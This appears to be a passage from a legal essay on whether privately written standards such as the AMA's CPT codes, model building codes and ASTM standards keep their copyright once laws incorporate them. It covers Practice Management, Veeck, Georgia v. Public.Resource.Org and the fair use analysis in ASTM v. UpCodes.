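The order also deleted a sentence about the AMA's antitrust defences. The AMA had invoked a doctrine that protects people from antitrust liability for lobbying the government. The court had rejected this defence because misuse did not require an antitrust violation and because the AMA had not lobbied HCFA to adopt CPT. The order left only the second reason, so a standards body that did lobby for an exclusive licence could still try the argument.

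After losing, the AMA gave up its rights under the exclusivity clause and asked the Supreme Court to review the misuse ruling. The Court declined in June 1998. The Department had not taken a position on whether the ruling was correct, but it thought the AMA had taken steps to "purge" any misuse and that the decision might have little further effect.

### The 2026 lawsuit in Illinois

PatientRightsAdvocate.org (PRA), a non-profit that campaigns for open healthcare prices, sued the AMA in a federal court in Chicago on 13 August 2026. It wants to scan the 2026 CPT book and post a free, searchable copy online. It has not copied anything yet, and has asked the court to declare that its plan is lawful.

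PRA took care to buy the book from another seller without accepting an AMA licence, which should spare it the contract claim that Veeck faced over his disks. It was already a defendant in the same court, where the American Hospital Association had sued it in December 2025 over a hospital billing manual. PRA had only asked for confirmation that it could publish the manual. In their *Notice* (2026) to the judge in that case, Harris, Norris and Proctor described the issues in the two disputes as similar, ahead of a hearing set for 31 August.

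PRA's first theory is that CPT has no valid copyright. Part of the theory repeats the argument from *Veeck* that a text belongs to the public once it is law. PRA counts at least 15 states that expressly incorporate CPT by reference, and it also relies on the merger doctrine. PRA makes two further arguments that the Ninth Circuit did not consider.

A federal agency normally has to adopt a particular edition of a private standard and make a new rule to adopt the next. The HIPAA rule instead adopts CPT "as maintained and distributed by" the AMA, so each year's changes become compulsory without a new rule. PRA argues that this gives the AMA the power to make law, and that the government edicts doctrine should apply to it as it does to a legislature. This argument is stronger than the one Practice Management had in 1997, before the rule existed. Its weakness is that the Supreme Court has framed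 the doctrine around officials, while the AMA is a private association whose power over the codes the government could withdraw by changing the rule.

The other is that the government helped write CPT, and works by federal employees have no copyright. A federal representative voted on the Editorial Panel from the 1980s until at least 2018, but one vote in ten does not show that the representative wrote anything. PRA alleges that some codes came from this person but does not identify any. The 1983 agreement also required HCFA to print the AMA's copyright notice, which suggests that neither side considered HCFA a co-author.

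PRA's second theory is fair use, based mainly on recent decisions about standards incorporated into law. PRA also cites *Practice Management*, but that decision gives it little help. Browning mentioned fair use only as a possible remedy if people could not get CPT, and he did not apply the four factors.

The third theory is that the AMA's misuse never ended. PRA relies on *Morton Salt* (1942), a Supreme Court decision on patent misuse. Under that decision, an owner can enforce its rights again only after it has abandoned the improper practice and the consequences have "dissipated."

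PRA argues that the practice continues because CMS's current claims manual still provides that it "shall adopt and use" CPT. A July 1998 note on an AMA lawyer's letterhead also describes later amendments as leaving the original terms on the use of CPT unchanged. PRA reasons that if CMS must use a system that covers every procedure, it has no room for another. I would be surprised if this argument succeeded by itself. Browning condemned a promise not to use competitors' products, which is different from a promise to use CPT. CMS also does not act as if it were bound. Its proposed payment rule for 2027 would replace some CPT codes with CMS's own, according to the American Urological Association's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary*.

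A more serious argument is that the clause's consequences outlasted it. Doctors and insurers have spent decades building their systems around CPT, so giving up the clause did not take away the market position it may have helped the AMA gain. But PRA would have to show that the clause produced that position. The district court found in 1994 that HCFA had wanted a single national code on its own, and HCFA might well have kept CPT without any promise. If the AMA had to lose its market position before it could enforce its copyright, the suspension of enforcement could also last indefinitely, which would be hard to distinguish from invalidating the copyright.

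PRA's theories are also in some tension. PRA alleges that the AMA solicited the government to incorporate CPT into law. This would make the AMA look more like SBCCI, which urged towns to adopt its codes. But the Ninth Circuit rejected the AMA's lobbying defence because the AMA had not lobbied, so proof that it had might revive that defence.

The AMA told MedCity News that it would "vigorously defend" its intellectual property and that CPT is updated through an open process. According to the *Complaint*, the AMA had earlier argued in a brief in the UpCodes case that its copyright remains valid when CPT is incorporated into law, that posting CPT online is not fair use, and that it would not have enough incentive to produce CPT if it could not prevent copying. The court has not ruled on PRA's claims. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *PatientRightsAdvocate.org, Inc. v. American Medical Association*,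 lists the status as "Briefing is ongoing".

Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, so the judge may find *Practice Management* and *Veeck* persuasive but does not have to follow them. The AMA therefore cannot count on the Ninth Circuit's ruling that its copyright survived, nor can PRA count on the ruling that the AMA misused it. In 1998, the Department of Justice listed the Seventh Circuit among the courts that had left open whether copyright misuse was a defence, and PRA's misuse claim does not cite a Seventh Circuit decision adopting that defence. A 1997 Seventh Circuit decision helps the AMA because it held that a very similar code of dental procedures was not an uncopyrightable "system", but it does not settle what happens when the law requires people to use such a code.

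### Pressure from Congress and CMS

The lawsuit followed almost a year of political criticism. In October 2025, Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, wrote to the AMA that it had abused a "government-backed monopoly" by charging "exorbitant fees" that patients ultimately pay. The American Medical Association (2025) replied that CPT is a means of communication for the whole health system as well as a billing tool. In a second letter in December, Cassidy called the arrangement an "abusive monopoly" and questioned whether the AMA took enough outside advice on the codes (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

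The House Oversight Committee (2026) then asked CMS for a briefing on how the agency supervises CPT, because it suspected that the system's complexity was contributing to improper billing and raising costs. In July 2026, CMS invited comments on the harms of the AMA's "monopoly over CPT-4 licenses" and on possible alternatives, according to an American Medical Association (2026) summary.

Some of this criticism had little to do with copyright. Fierce Healthcare (2026) noted that Cassidy's questions followed the AMA's support for gender-affirming care for minors and often referred to it. According to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), politicians have attacked the CPT monopoly since the early 2000s, often after the AMA took a position they disliked, but have not meaningfully changed how the codes are set.

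These events also bear on Browning's prediction that HCFA would "no doubt" end the agreement if the AMA restricted access. The prediction is untested because the AMA has never stopped selling CPT. But although the agency could leave the agreement in 90 days, it was still asking the public what it could use instead of CPT 43 years after signing.

### What a regulator should put in the licence

*Practice Management* shows that a regulator's licence terms can determine whether the owner of a private scheme can enforce its copyright. HCFA could have required everyone to use only CPT without putting the AMA's copyright at risk. The problem was that HCFA promised the AMA it would do so in return for the licence. A regulator that required companies to report AI incidents using a privately owned set of codes could likewise choose a single scheme, but it should keep the right to adopt or test another.

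The misuse defence is an unreliable way to give people access, though. It helped Practice Management because the AMA's licence barred HCFA from using competing coding systems, and the AMA responded by giving up that clause. A regulator that wants companies to copy a scheme into their software, or auditors to quote it in reports, needs to negotiate for those rights before making the scheme compulsory. HCFA obtained free use for its own programmes but left doctors and insurers to deal with the AMA for most other purposes. It had the most bargaining power before it required CPT, when it could still have chosen or written another system.

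The regulator also has to decide who controls updates. Automatic adoption of each new edition saves work and keeps the rule current. But if the Illinois court accepts PRA's argument about delegated lawmaking, the owner could lose its copyright because of automatic adoption. Both the regulator and the owner would then have a reason to want the regulator to approve each edition before it takes effect.

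## When a text is "the law" and when the law only refers to it

In *Veeck*, the Fifth Circuit held that anyone could copy SBCCI's building code as the law of Anna, where builders had to follow it. Five years earlier, in *Practice Management*, the Ninth Circuit had held that the AMA kept its copyright in billing codes that doctors had to use. Judge Jones, who wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion, did not think she was disagreeing with the Ninth Circuit, despite the apparent conflict. She distinguished "references to extrinsic standards" from "the wholesale adoption of a model code promoted by its author".

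Jones reasoned that a town turns a model code into law by enacting it. When a statute refers to an extrinsic standard, people have to consult or use someone else's work to meet their obligations, but the work itself does not "become law". She also explained *Practice Management* more narrowly. HCFA's official coding system combined CPT with HCFA's own codes, and the publisher wanted to sell the AMA's book, not HCFA's system. Jones thought it unclear how the Ninth Circuit would have ruled on a copy of the official system.

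The distinction is easy to apply to a building code or a schoolbook, but much harder to apply to a standard like ASTM A252, which ASTM wrote for industry and which a building code later made compulsory for steel piles.

### Used-car values and schoolbooks

Jones also had to deal with *CCC Information Services, Inc. v. Maclean Hunter Market Reports, Inc.* (1994), which Browning had cited. In that case, Judge Leval of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, considered whether a guide to used-car prices had lost its copyright because state insurance rules used its figures.

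The guide was the *Automobile Red Book*, which Maclean Hunter and its predecessors had published since 1911. Eight times a year, its editors predicted what average examples of most used cars up to seven years old would be worth over the next six weeks. CCC Information Services, which ran a competing computer service, tried and failed to get a licence for the figures in 1981. By 1988 it was copying them into its database and selling them, and many Red Book subscribers cancelled and bought CCC's service instead.

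In several states, an insurer that wrote off a car had to pay at least the Red Book value, or the average of the Red Book and a rival guide, unless it used another approved method. These rules created demand for the average, which CCC sold to its customers. CCC argued that the Red Book had entered the public domain when the states adopted its values, because the public must have free access to the law. The trial court agreed, but the Second Circuit reversed and ordered judgment for Maclean Hunter.

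Most of Leval's opinion concerns whether the Red Book was original enough for copyright and whether its figures were ideas, which nobody can own. He dealt with the public-domain argument briefly at the end. He accepted that CCC had policy reasons on its side but raised two objections. First, ending the copyright might amount to taking the owner's property without paying for it. Second, pupils cannot comply with a compulsory curriculum without using the assigned books, yet Leval thought courts were unlikely to hold that all those books had lost their copyright.

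The schoolbook example shows that a work does not enter the public domain just because people need it to comply with the law. It shows little about building codes, because a novel that a pupil has to read does not set out her legal duties. A closer comparison would be a privately written curriculum that a state enacted into law, since teachers would have to read it to find out what they must teach.

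Leval also rejected CCC's merger argument, but his reasons suit price guides better than technical standards. He distinguished ideas that explain something or solve a problem, which the public needs to use freely, from ideas that mainly express taste or opinion. The Red Book's editors gave opinions about prices, so he thought a court could refuse to apply merger without much harm to public debate. A maximum tolerance for the wall of a steel pile looks more like the solution to a problem. Even so, merger would help a copier in New York less than it helped Veeck, because the Second Circuit uses it to decide whether particular copying infringes, while Jones used it to decide whether the text could have copyright at all.

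### The takings argument

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". If adoption ended copyright, a legislature could destroy much of the value of a book like the Red Book by naming it in a statute. Leval thought such a rule would raise "very substantial problems" under this clause.

Jones met this objection with the answer she gave on section 201(e), that SBCCI had urged towns to adopt its codes. The Department of Justice likewise thought that SBCCI's invitation to the towns would presumably defeat any takings claim. Jones added that neither "CCC nor AMA" had solicited adoption of their works. By "CCC" she must have meant Maclean Hunter, because CCC was the copier. Leval's objection still stands for an owner that did not solicit adoption.

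But the takings argument supports a claim for payment more directly than it supports the copyright. The Constitution allows the government to take property for public use if it pays, so a court could let the public copy a standard and require the government to compensate its owner. Federal law already provides for "reasonable and entire compensation" when the US government infringes a copyright, as Band (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Jonathan Band on Behalf of the Library Copyright Alliance*. Leval's caution still makes sense where a legislature adopted a standard without expecting to pay for it, because ending the copyright would expose the state to a claim for compensation.

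According to the Congressional Research Service, standards bodies have sued people who copy their texts but have never brought a takings claim against a government for adopting a standard. To bring one, a body would have to argue that adoption had ended its copyright, which it denies when it sues people for copying. A claim against a state might also fail because states have immunity from copyright suits. And a court might treat the loss as the effect of a regulation, which requires payment only if the regulation goes "too far", rather than as an outright taking, which always requires payment.

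### The Solicitor General's five differences

Theodore Olson was the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court. In the Department of Justice's May 2003 brief, he advised the Court not to review *Veeck* because he saw no real conflict between the appeals courts. He listed five features of the case that were missing from the Red Book case, *Practice Management* or both:

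1. SBCCI wrote its codes only for enactment and invited the towns to enact them.
2. The codes governed the everyday conduct of businesses and ordinary citizens. CPT, by contrast, was part of the procedure for claiming a government benefit.
3. The codes themselves regulated an entire area of private activity. The Red Book and CPT did not regulate anyone, and the rules that made people use them were in ordinary statutes and regulations without copyright.
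4. Violating the codes was a crime.
5. Veeck published the codes only as the law of Anna and Savoy. CCC and Practice Management wanted courts to declare that the works had lost their copyright altogether.

Olson did not rank these features or explain how many a text needs. He showed that the cases differed without establishing which differences should matter. He acknowledged a "wide variety" of government uses falling between those in *Veeck* and *Practice Management*, and wanted the lower courts to work through them. By his department's count, federal regulations contained more than 7,000 references to private codes and standards.

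The most important feature is whether the private text itself sets the rules, because it affects whether people can learn their duties without that text. A builder could learn almost nothing from Anna's ordinance without SBCCI's code. An insurer without the Red Book would still know that it had to pay a minimum value, and could calculate that value by another approved method.

The distinction is not entirely clear, though. When an insurer did rely on the Red Book, the printed figure set the minimum it could pay. If a state made the book the only permitted measure, insurers would need a copy to know what they owed. The remaining difference would be that Maclean Hunter's editors predicted prices, whereas SBCCI wrote rules for people to obey.

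A standard's purpose, and whether its owner invited adoption, matter to whether the owner has been treated fairly. Jones thought people who write extrinsic standards "deserve incentives", while a model code "serves no other purpose than to become law". An owner that asks for adoption also has little reason to complain about the consequences. But a builder has to obey a compulsory standard, and so needs its text, whatever its author intended.

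Purpose can also be mixed or change over time. Band, who represented two library associations that oppose copyright in incorporated standards, testified that standards bodies often finish a standard and then lobby governments to adopt it. A court would have to decide whether the original purpose or the later lobbying counts.

The number of people whose everyday conduct a text governs cannot decide whether it is law, since a tax provision that affects only a few companies is as free to copy as a speed limit. Olson also mentioned that SBCCI's codes did not involve "exceptional and unusually pervasive government regulation of a highly specialized industry". He evidently thought that such an industry might be different, but he did not explain why its members should have less right to copy their rules. His contrast with CPT is also out of date, since HIPAA now requires private insurers to use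 CPT too.

Criminal penalties make it more important that people can find the rule, but a text can be law without them, because much law is not criminal. Jones included the Texas Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business transactions, among the texts that nobody can own. Where the penalty appears also depends on drafting. SBCCI put a misdemeanour clause in its building code, but a legislature can attach the same penalty to any standard by writing the clause into its own statute.

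How Veeck labelled his copies helps to show what he copied and whether he stayed within the enacted text. The labels have no bearing on whether that text was law, because Anna's building code had the same legal force before he put it on his website.

### A standard written for industry and later made compulsory

Suppose a manufacturers' association publishes a strength test for ladders, and its members use it voluntarily. Ten years later, a state makes it a crime to sell a ladder that fails the test. The association did not ask for the law. A consumer group now wants to post the test online as the state's ladder rule.

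The differences Olson identifies support both sides here. The association wrote the test for its members and did not seek its adoption, which favours keeping the copyright. Other facts weigh against the copyright, because the test sets out what the law requires of sellers, sellers face criminal penalties, and the consumer group has labelled the test as law.

Jones confined her holding to model codes, so it does not cover the ladder test, but her reasons seem to. A seller cannot safely rely on a paraphrase when a conviction may depend on the exact text. Critics of the rule would want to quote it for the same reasons as critics of Anna's building code. Because Jones's reasons seem to apply more broadly than her holding, a later court could follow *Veeck* and still decide the ladder case either way.

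The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would probably preserve the copyright as long as sellers could buy the test. But Olson did not think the court's general remarks in *Practice Management* would settle a case about an enacted building code, and a test with criminal penalties falls between that case and an enacted code.

Such cases would be easier if courts asked separately whether the public may copy the text and whether the government owes the owner anything. The first answer should depend mainly on whether the text sets out a legal duty, and the second largely on whether the owner sought its adoption. Courts have usually considered the questions together because the owner sues the copier and the government is not a party. As a result, an owner's complaint about the government's actions becomes a reason to stop someone else from copying.

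How a legislature adopts a text is a poor guide to whether it has enacted the text or only referred to it. Band argued that a standard would "unquestionably" be in the public domain if an agency copied it word for word into a regulation. He attributed incorporation by reference largely to printing costs, because it kept the official volumes shorter. On that view, the ladder test would lose its copyright if the state printed it but might keep it if the state cited only its title, even though sellers would have the same duties. SBCCI's rule against reprinting its codes in ordinances shows that an owner may also influence which method a town uses.

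### *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2020, in a case about notes printed alongside Georgia's statutes. The *Official Code of Georgia Annotated* contains every current state statute, each followed by annotations that have no legal force, such as summaries of court decisions and lists of law review articles. A state body, the Code Revision Commission, assembles the code. It consists mostly of legislators and gets its money from the legislature's budget, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Georgia v. Public Resource.Org, Inc* (2020).

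LexisNexis, a private publisher, drafted the annotations under an agreement that gave the copyright to the Commission. In return, LexisNexis got the exclusive right to publish the annotated code, but it had to put the statutes online for free without the annotations. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes legal materials, posted the whole code, including the annotations, and the Commission sued it.

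Georgia lost five to four. SCOTUSblog's *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org Inc* (2020) lists Thomas, Alito, Breyer and Ginsburg as the dissenters. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that had filed a brief supporting Public.Resource.Org, notes in *Supreme Court Holds That Annotated State Codes Are Unprotectable by Copyright* (2020) that these were the Court's four oldest members.

Chief Justice Roberts based the result on who the author was. A court should first ask whether the author is a judge or a legislator. If so, nothing that person creates in the course of judicial or legislative duties can be copyrighted, whether or not it is binding. LexisNexis's staff wrote the annotations for the Commission, which was an arm of the legislature, so the legislature was the author for copyright purposes.

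Roberts wrote that the rule rests on the principle that "no one can own the law" and does not cover private authors who "lack the authority to make or interpret the law". Lawyers on both sides of the dispute over standards have relied on the decision ever since.

### Does *Georgia* undermine *Veeck*?

The argument against *Veeck* starts with how differently Jones and Roberts read the same nineteenth-century decisions. Jones took *Banks* to mean that the law has no copyright, whoever wrote it, while Roberts took *Banks* and the related cases to mean that certain officials cannot be authors. On Roberts's reading, a court should not ask whether a text has the force of law, as Jones did with SBCCI's codes.

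The International Code Council, which publishes the model building code that Philadelphia adopted, made this argument within days in *Supreme Court decision bolsters the Code Council's copyright case* (2020). It claimed that the Court had "expressly rejected" the defence of UpCodes, the company it was suing for copying its codes. The government edicts doctrine is an interpretation of the word "author" in the Copyright Act. SBCCI was plainly the author of its codes when it published them, and no provision of the Act changes that when a town council votes to adopt them.

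The best defence of *Veeck* is that Roberts held that copyright can be denied to a text without legal force, but did not decide whether legal force can be enough to deny it. Georgia's annotations were not binding, so the Court had to explain why they had no copyright anyway, and it did not have to consider a binding text written by a private party.

Jones's example of lobbyists who draft bills also counts against an author-only rule. A lobbyist is a private author with no authority to make law, so on the strictest reading of *Georgia* he could own the copyright in a statute that the legislature passed in his words. To avoid this, a court has to accept either that legislators become a text's authors when they enact it or that enacted text is free to copy for some other reason. Either answer would also help someone who copies an enacted model code.

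The criticism seriously weakens Jones's reading of *Banks*, because she treated the author's identity as irrelevant and Roberts based his rule on it. But the lobbyist example shows that the author rule cannot be the only reason statutes are free to copy, so *Veeck*'s result can stand even if part of its reasoning is wrong. The merger holding also does not depend on *Banks*, though it has the weaknesses that Judge Higginbotham identified.

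The Supreme Court has not decided whether privately developed standards enter the public domain when they are incorporated into law. Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), who want Congress to strengthen protection for standards bodies, acknowledge in *IBR and Fair Use* that *Georgia* left this question open. Band, who believes that incorporated standards are in the public domain, also acknowledges that the Court has not ruled directly on them.

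### *International Code Council v. UpCodes*

The first major decision to apply *Georgia* to model codes came a month later, in the Council's own case. The U.S. District Court in New York had to follow the Second Circuit's Red Book decision but not *Veeck*, and it found a way to use both.

The court first held that the government edicts doctrine did not decide the case, because the Council was a private author. But it treated that doctrine as only one way of ensuring that nobody owns the law. A private citizen who writes a successful ballot initiative, for example, cannot claim copyright in the resulting statute. The court therefore asked whether the Council's codes had become law.

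It accepted from the Red Book decision that a mere reference does not turn a private work into law. In "limited circumstances", however, substantial adoption by a government can. The court listed five considerations:

- whether the author intended or encouraged adoption
- whether the work governs public conduct comprehensively, like a law of general applicability
- whether it expressly regulates a broad area of private activity
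- whether it provides penalties or sanctions
- whether the copier published and identified it as part of the law

These are Olson's five differences with some changes. He had described codes written solely for enactment, while the court asked only whether the author intended or encouraged adoption. The court's version could include an industry standard whose owner later campaigned for its adoption. The court also counted noncriminal penalties. But it looked for penalties in the private work itself, so this factor would weigh against treating the ladder test as law if the state had put the penalty in its own statute.

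The court did not say how to weigh the considerations when they conflict. The last consideration fits awkwardly with the others, since whether a code is law cannot depend on who posts it. It makes more sense as a condition on how people may copy a text that has already become law. The court in effect used it that way when it refused to decide, without a trial, whether UpCodes had mixed enacted text with parts of the model codes that no government had adopted.

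The Council also raised the takings argument. The court answered that someone who voluntarily provides property to a government can reasonably expect only the protection that the government has explicitly promised. The Council had encouraged adoption, so it could not claim protection that no government had promised. Like Jones's reply to SBCCI, this answer would not apply to the ladder manufacturers.

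According to a post on Rebecca Tushnet's blog, *copyright in model codes after Georgia v. PublicResource.Org* (2020), the court accepted that nobody infringes copyright by sharing the law with the public, either because the law has no copyright or because the copying is fair use. The court relied on both grounds, which makes its decision weaker authority for the view that enacted codes have no copyright, because a judge could accept the result on fair use alone.

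Later trial courts have tended to do this, according to the Congressional Research Service. One refused to order UpCodes to take down building codes for healthcare facilities. It sympathized with the view that adopted codes are free to copy but relied on fair use. Another held that the National Fire Protection Association owned a valid copyright in its standards whether or not governments had incorporated them. It rejected the merger and government edicts arguments and left fair use for a trial, but the parties settled before the trial took place.

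### What is settled, circuit by circuit

Anyone may copy U.S. statutes and judicial opinions. After *Georgia*, the same is true of non-binding material that judges and legislators produce as part of their official duties. No federal appeals court has held that a private work loses its copyright merely because a law mentions it. The courts disagree, or have not decided, how far a law must go in adopting a work before the work loses its copyright.

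| Appeals court | What it has decided | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| First Circuit | In *BOCA* (1980), it doubted that a private body could control copies of an enacted building code. | It made no final ruling on the copyright. |
| Second Circuit | A state's reference to the Red Book did not end its copyright (1994). | It has not ruled on enacted model codes. The 2020 UpCodes decision came from a trial court and does not bind other judges. |
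| Third Circuit | UpCodes' posting of ASTM standards was probably fair use (2026). | It did not need to decide whether incorporation had ended the copyright. |
| Fifth Circuit | Anyone may copy an enacted model code as law (*Veeck*, 2002). The court applied this to Canadian codes in 2024. | *Veeck* does not cover extrinsic standards. |
| Ninth Circuit | CPT kept its copyright although regulations required its use (1997). | It has not ruled on a model code written for enactment. |
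| D.C. Circuit | Non-commercial posting of standards as incorporated into law is fair use (2023). | It avoided the constitutional questions and decided the case on fair use. |

So none of these circuits has settled whether a compulsory industry standard like the ladder test is in the public domain. The Fifth Circuit could extend *Veeck* to it or treat it as an extrinsic standard, and the Ninth could follow *Practice Management* or limit that case to reference works. The Third and D.C. Circuits have dealt with standards of this kind, but they considered whether the copying was fair use and left the public domain question open.

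## Fair use: republishing a standard that remains under copyright

A court that decides a case on fair use does not have to say whether a standard lost its copyright when it became law. It can assume the copyright is valid and ask only whether this copier had a good enough reason to copy. UpCodes gave the Third Circuit several other grounds for ruling in its favour, but Judge Restrepo set them aside in a one-sentence footnote because fair use was enough to decide the appeal.

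Judges have good reasons to prefer deciding these cases on fair use. A ruling that incorporation ends copyright would affect thousands of standards at once and raise the question of compensation for their owners, whereas a fair use ruling settles one dispute. But the legal status of the text still matters, because a copier's best argument for fair use is that the text it copied is law.

### *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*

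Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that won the Georgia case, also posted hundreds of copyrighted technical standards on its website. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it in a federal court in Washington in 2013. Restrepo traces what followed:

- In 2017, the trial court ruled for ASTM without a trial and permanently barred Public Resource from posting the standards.
- In 2018, the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision and told the trial court to consider fair use on fuller evidence.
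- In 2022, the trial court held that posting standards incorporated into law was fair use.
- In 2023, the D.C. Circuit agreed, in a ruling that covered 184 standards.

The 2023 court based its decision mainly on the purpose of the copying. Standards bodies write standards to record good engineering practice, while Public Resource wanted to give the public a free and complete collection of the law. Its collection supported that claim because it included standards that their publishers had since replaced or withdrawn. A builder still needs a withdrawn standard if the law names it, even though it is of little use to an engineer looking for current best practice.

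The two appeal decisions differ on how much of a standard a website may post. In 2018, the court thought Public Resource would have a strong argument if it copied only text of "legal import", rather than text that "does not govern any conduct". Standards bodies could then argue that copying notes and appendices was not fair use. In 2023, the court held that when an agency gives legal effect to an entire standard, copying all of it is reasonable. It added that even background material can help people understand their duties.

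Ten years after the standards bodies sued, the evidence still "cast doubt" on their claims of significant harm, and the D.C. Circuit found that the effect on the market did not weigh much for or against fair use.

Unlike Public Resource, which was a non-profit, UpCodes is a business. The standards it posted became law only because the law adopted another private code that referred to them, whereas the law named all 184 standards in the Public Resource case directly.

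### Does UpCodes use the standards for a different purpose?

UpCodes began posting the ten ASTM standards in April 2024 without a licence. Anyone who opens a free account can read and copy them. Customers pay for extra tools, such as bookmarks, annotation and AI features. ASTM sued in Pennsylvania and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have made UpCodes take the standards down until the case ended. Judge Anita Brody denied the request in October 2024, and the Third Circuit upheld her decision on 7 April 2026.

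The first fair use factor is the purpose and character of the use. Copying is transformative when its purpose differs from that of the original, and this favours fair use. Restrepo found the D.C. Circuit's reasoning persuasive and applied it to UpCodes because of how the website works:

- It posts only standards that a law has incorporated.
- It keeps the edition that the law adopted, even after ASTM publishes a newer one.
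- A reader has to choose a jurisdiction before opening a standard, which then appears under the building code that adopted it.
- If a jurisdiction has amended a standard, the site shows the amended text.

ASTM objected that UpCodes had added nothing to the standards. Restrepo answered that a use can be transformative without changing a word, as the Second, Fourth and D.C. Circuits had held. He distinguished *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), in which the Second Circuit ruled against the Internet Archive, a non-profit that had scanned publishers' books and offered free digital copies. The Internet Archive gave people the books to read, the same purpose for which the publishers sold them.

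ASTM's better argument was that it also sells standards to people who need to comply with building codes. Its subscription package *ASTM Standards in Building Codes* contains more than 2,300 standards. Restrepo accepted that the two services had some of the same users but did not think this ruled out transformative use. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court had found Google's copying of computer code transformative even though Google copied it partly for the same reason it was written.

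ASTM's subscription package could still change the result. The judges did not know whether it included the outdated editions that the law requires, or whether it arranged them by building code as UpCodes does. Some evidence indicated that it contained only the latest versions, while other evidence suggested that certain subscribers could also open historical ones. If ASTM can prove that it already sells the legally binding editions arranged by building code, its purpose and UpCodes's will look much more alike.

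### The *Warhol* objection

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the Third Circuit misread the Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In that case, the foundation had licensed Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that this use had essentially the same purpose as the photograph, so the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith. It told courts to examine what a copier does with a work rather than the copier's stated intent.

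The Copyright Alliance argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that the Third Circuit relied on UpCodes' mission statement, even though any company can describe itself as serving the public. It says ASTM and UpCodes provided the same text to the same professionals, so the difference between "the law" and "best practices" was only one of "framing and marketing".

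The complaint about the mission statement is overstated. Restrepo quoted the statement but also relied on the website's practices, and a company that only wanted to undercut ASTM would have little reason to post nine superseded standards and leave out the new ones. The criticism about shared users is harder to answer, because a contractor who opens A252 on UpCodes to check a steel pile uses it exactly as he would use a copy from ASTM.

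But *Warhol* also allows for this situation. When two uses have similar purposes, the copier needs an independent justification for borrowing from that particular work. A parodist, for example, has to imitate the song he is mocking. Restrepo thought UpCodes had a "particularly compelling" justification because nobody can publish the law without copying its text. This is a stronger basis for the decision than the supposed difference in purpose. The Alliance warned that the same logic would excuse "almost any type of piracy", including piracy of films and novels, but this justification does not cover those works because no law requires people to obey them.

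However, the justification works only if an incorporated standard is part of the law. Restrepo treated it as such when he wrote that "the law itself" includes standards incorporated by reference. In effect, he accepted much of the premise behind *Veeck* and drew a narrower conclusion, that the text's legal status gives people a reason to copy it but does not necessarily end the copyright.

### A free text on a commercial website

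Courts also consider under the first factor whether a use is commercial. Brody had called UpCodes' use "largely noncommercial". Restrepo was more cautious, concluding that the point "does little to help either party". UpCodes is a for-profit company, and free standards probably bring it visitors, some of whom become customers. ASTM also had evidence of an email exchange in which UpCodes showed interest in a paying customer's need for certain standards. But nobody pays for the text, and the evidence did not show how much UpCodes earned indirectly. By contrast, the Third Circuit had earlier found a use commercial in *Video Pipeline*, where a company charged people to stream the owner's works.

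Copyhype's *Should fair use give an advantage to certain business models?* calls this comparison a logical mistake. Charging for a work makes a use commercial, but giving the work away does not necessarily make the use noncommercial. Search engines and social media companies, for example, make a great deal of money from free services.

That is right economically, and a court should not infer from a price of zero that a company is acting in the public interest. But the point probably would not have changed the result, because Restrepo counted UpCodes' for-profit status and indirect benefits and held that the first factor would favour UpCodes even if they weighed slightly against it. Clear evidence that visitors came for ASTM's standards and then bought subscriptions would be more damaging to UpCodes.

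### How much of A252 could UpCodes copy?

The second factor, the nature of the work, strongly favoured UpCodes. Copyright protects factual works less than fiction, and technical standards are mostly factual. Restrepo added that incorporation moved the standards "even further to the periphery" of what copyright protects. The standards were named in the building code rather than in the city's own ordinance, but ASTM did not explain why that should matter. The court therefore extended the D.C. Circuit's approach to cover indirect incorporation without hearing much argument against it.

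The third factor is the amount copied. UpCodes copied the standards in full, which normally counts against fair use, but the court asks whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose. ASTM argued that UpCodes should at least have left out the parts of each standard labelled non-mandatory, such as explanatory notes and appendices.

Restrepo used A252, the steel-pile standard, to explain why UpCodes could include non-mandatory appendices. The mandatory text sets a 12.5% tolerance for wall thickness, and a table in the appendix gives the resulting minimum for a range of nominal thicknesses. A builder checking whether a particular pile is legal would look at the table.

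The example is weaker than it first appears, because a builder could also calculate the minimum by multiplying the nominal thickness by 0.875. The table saves effort and prevents mistakes, but it does not supply a missing rule. Restrepo is more persuasive on the general point that non-mandatory text can affect how a court or an inspector reads the mandatory text, and that a ban on copying it "would be blind to the realities of how people interpret and use law".

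Restrepo added a limit in footnote 9. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates private standards work in the United States, had warned about standards that a code "merely referenced". He answered that UpCodes could not necessarily copy all of such a standard. How much of the standard becomes part of the code, and therefore how much a copier can justify posting, depends on the scope of the reference.

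The building code's reference to A252 covered the whole standard. If the code had required piles to meet only the wall-thickness limit in a numbered clause, UpCodes could have justified posting that clause, and perhaps the definitions and table that help explain it, but it would have had a much weaker reason to post the rest.

The court examined only A252 closely. It allowed UpCodes to copy the other nine standards in full to the extent that the same analysis applied, noting that ASTM had made "little effort" to dispute this. A standards body that argued each reference separately might win on some of them.

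### How much would ASTM lose?

The fourth factor is how the copying affects the market for the work, including what would happen if many others did the same. Brody had found that UpCodes' copies were an effective substitute for ASTM's, and Restrepo accepted this. Losses from substitution count under copyright law, but he did not think ASTM had shown that they would be large.

ASTM pointed out that some people who opened the standards on UpCodes were known subscribers or had email addresses at the same organizations as subscribers, but this did not show that any subscriber had cancelled. ASTM also relied on the fact that 70% of its revenue comes from selling standards, but did not show how much of that came from standards that had become law. If those standards made up a tenth of sales, 7% of its revenue would be exposed to copying, or 35% if they made up half.

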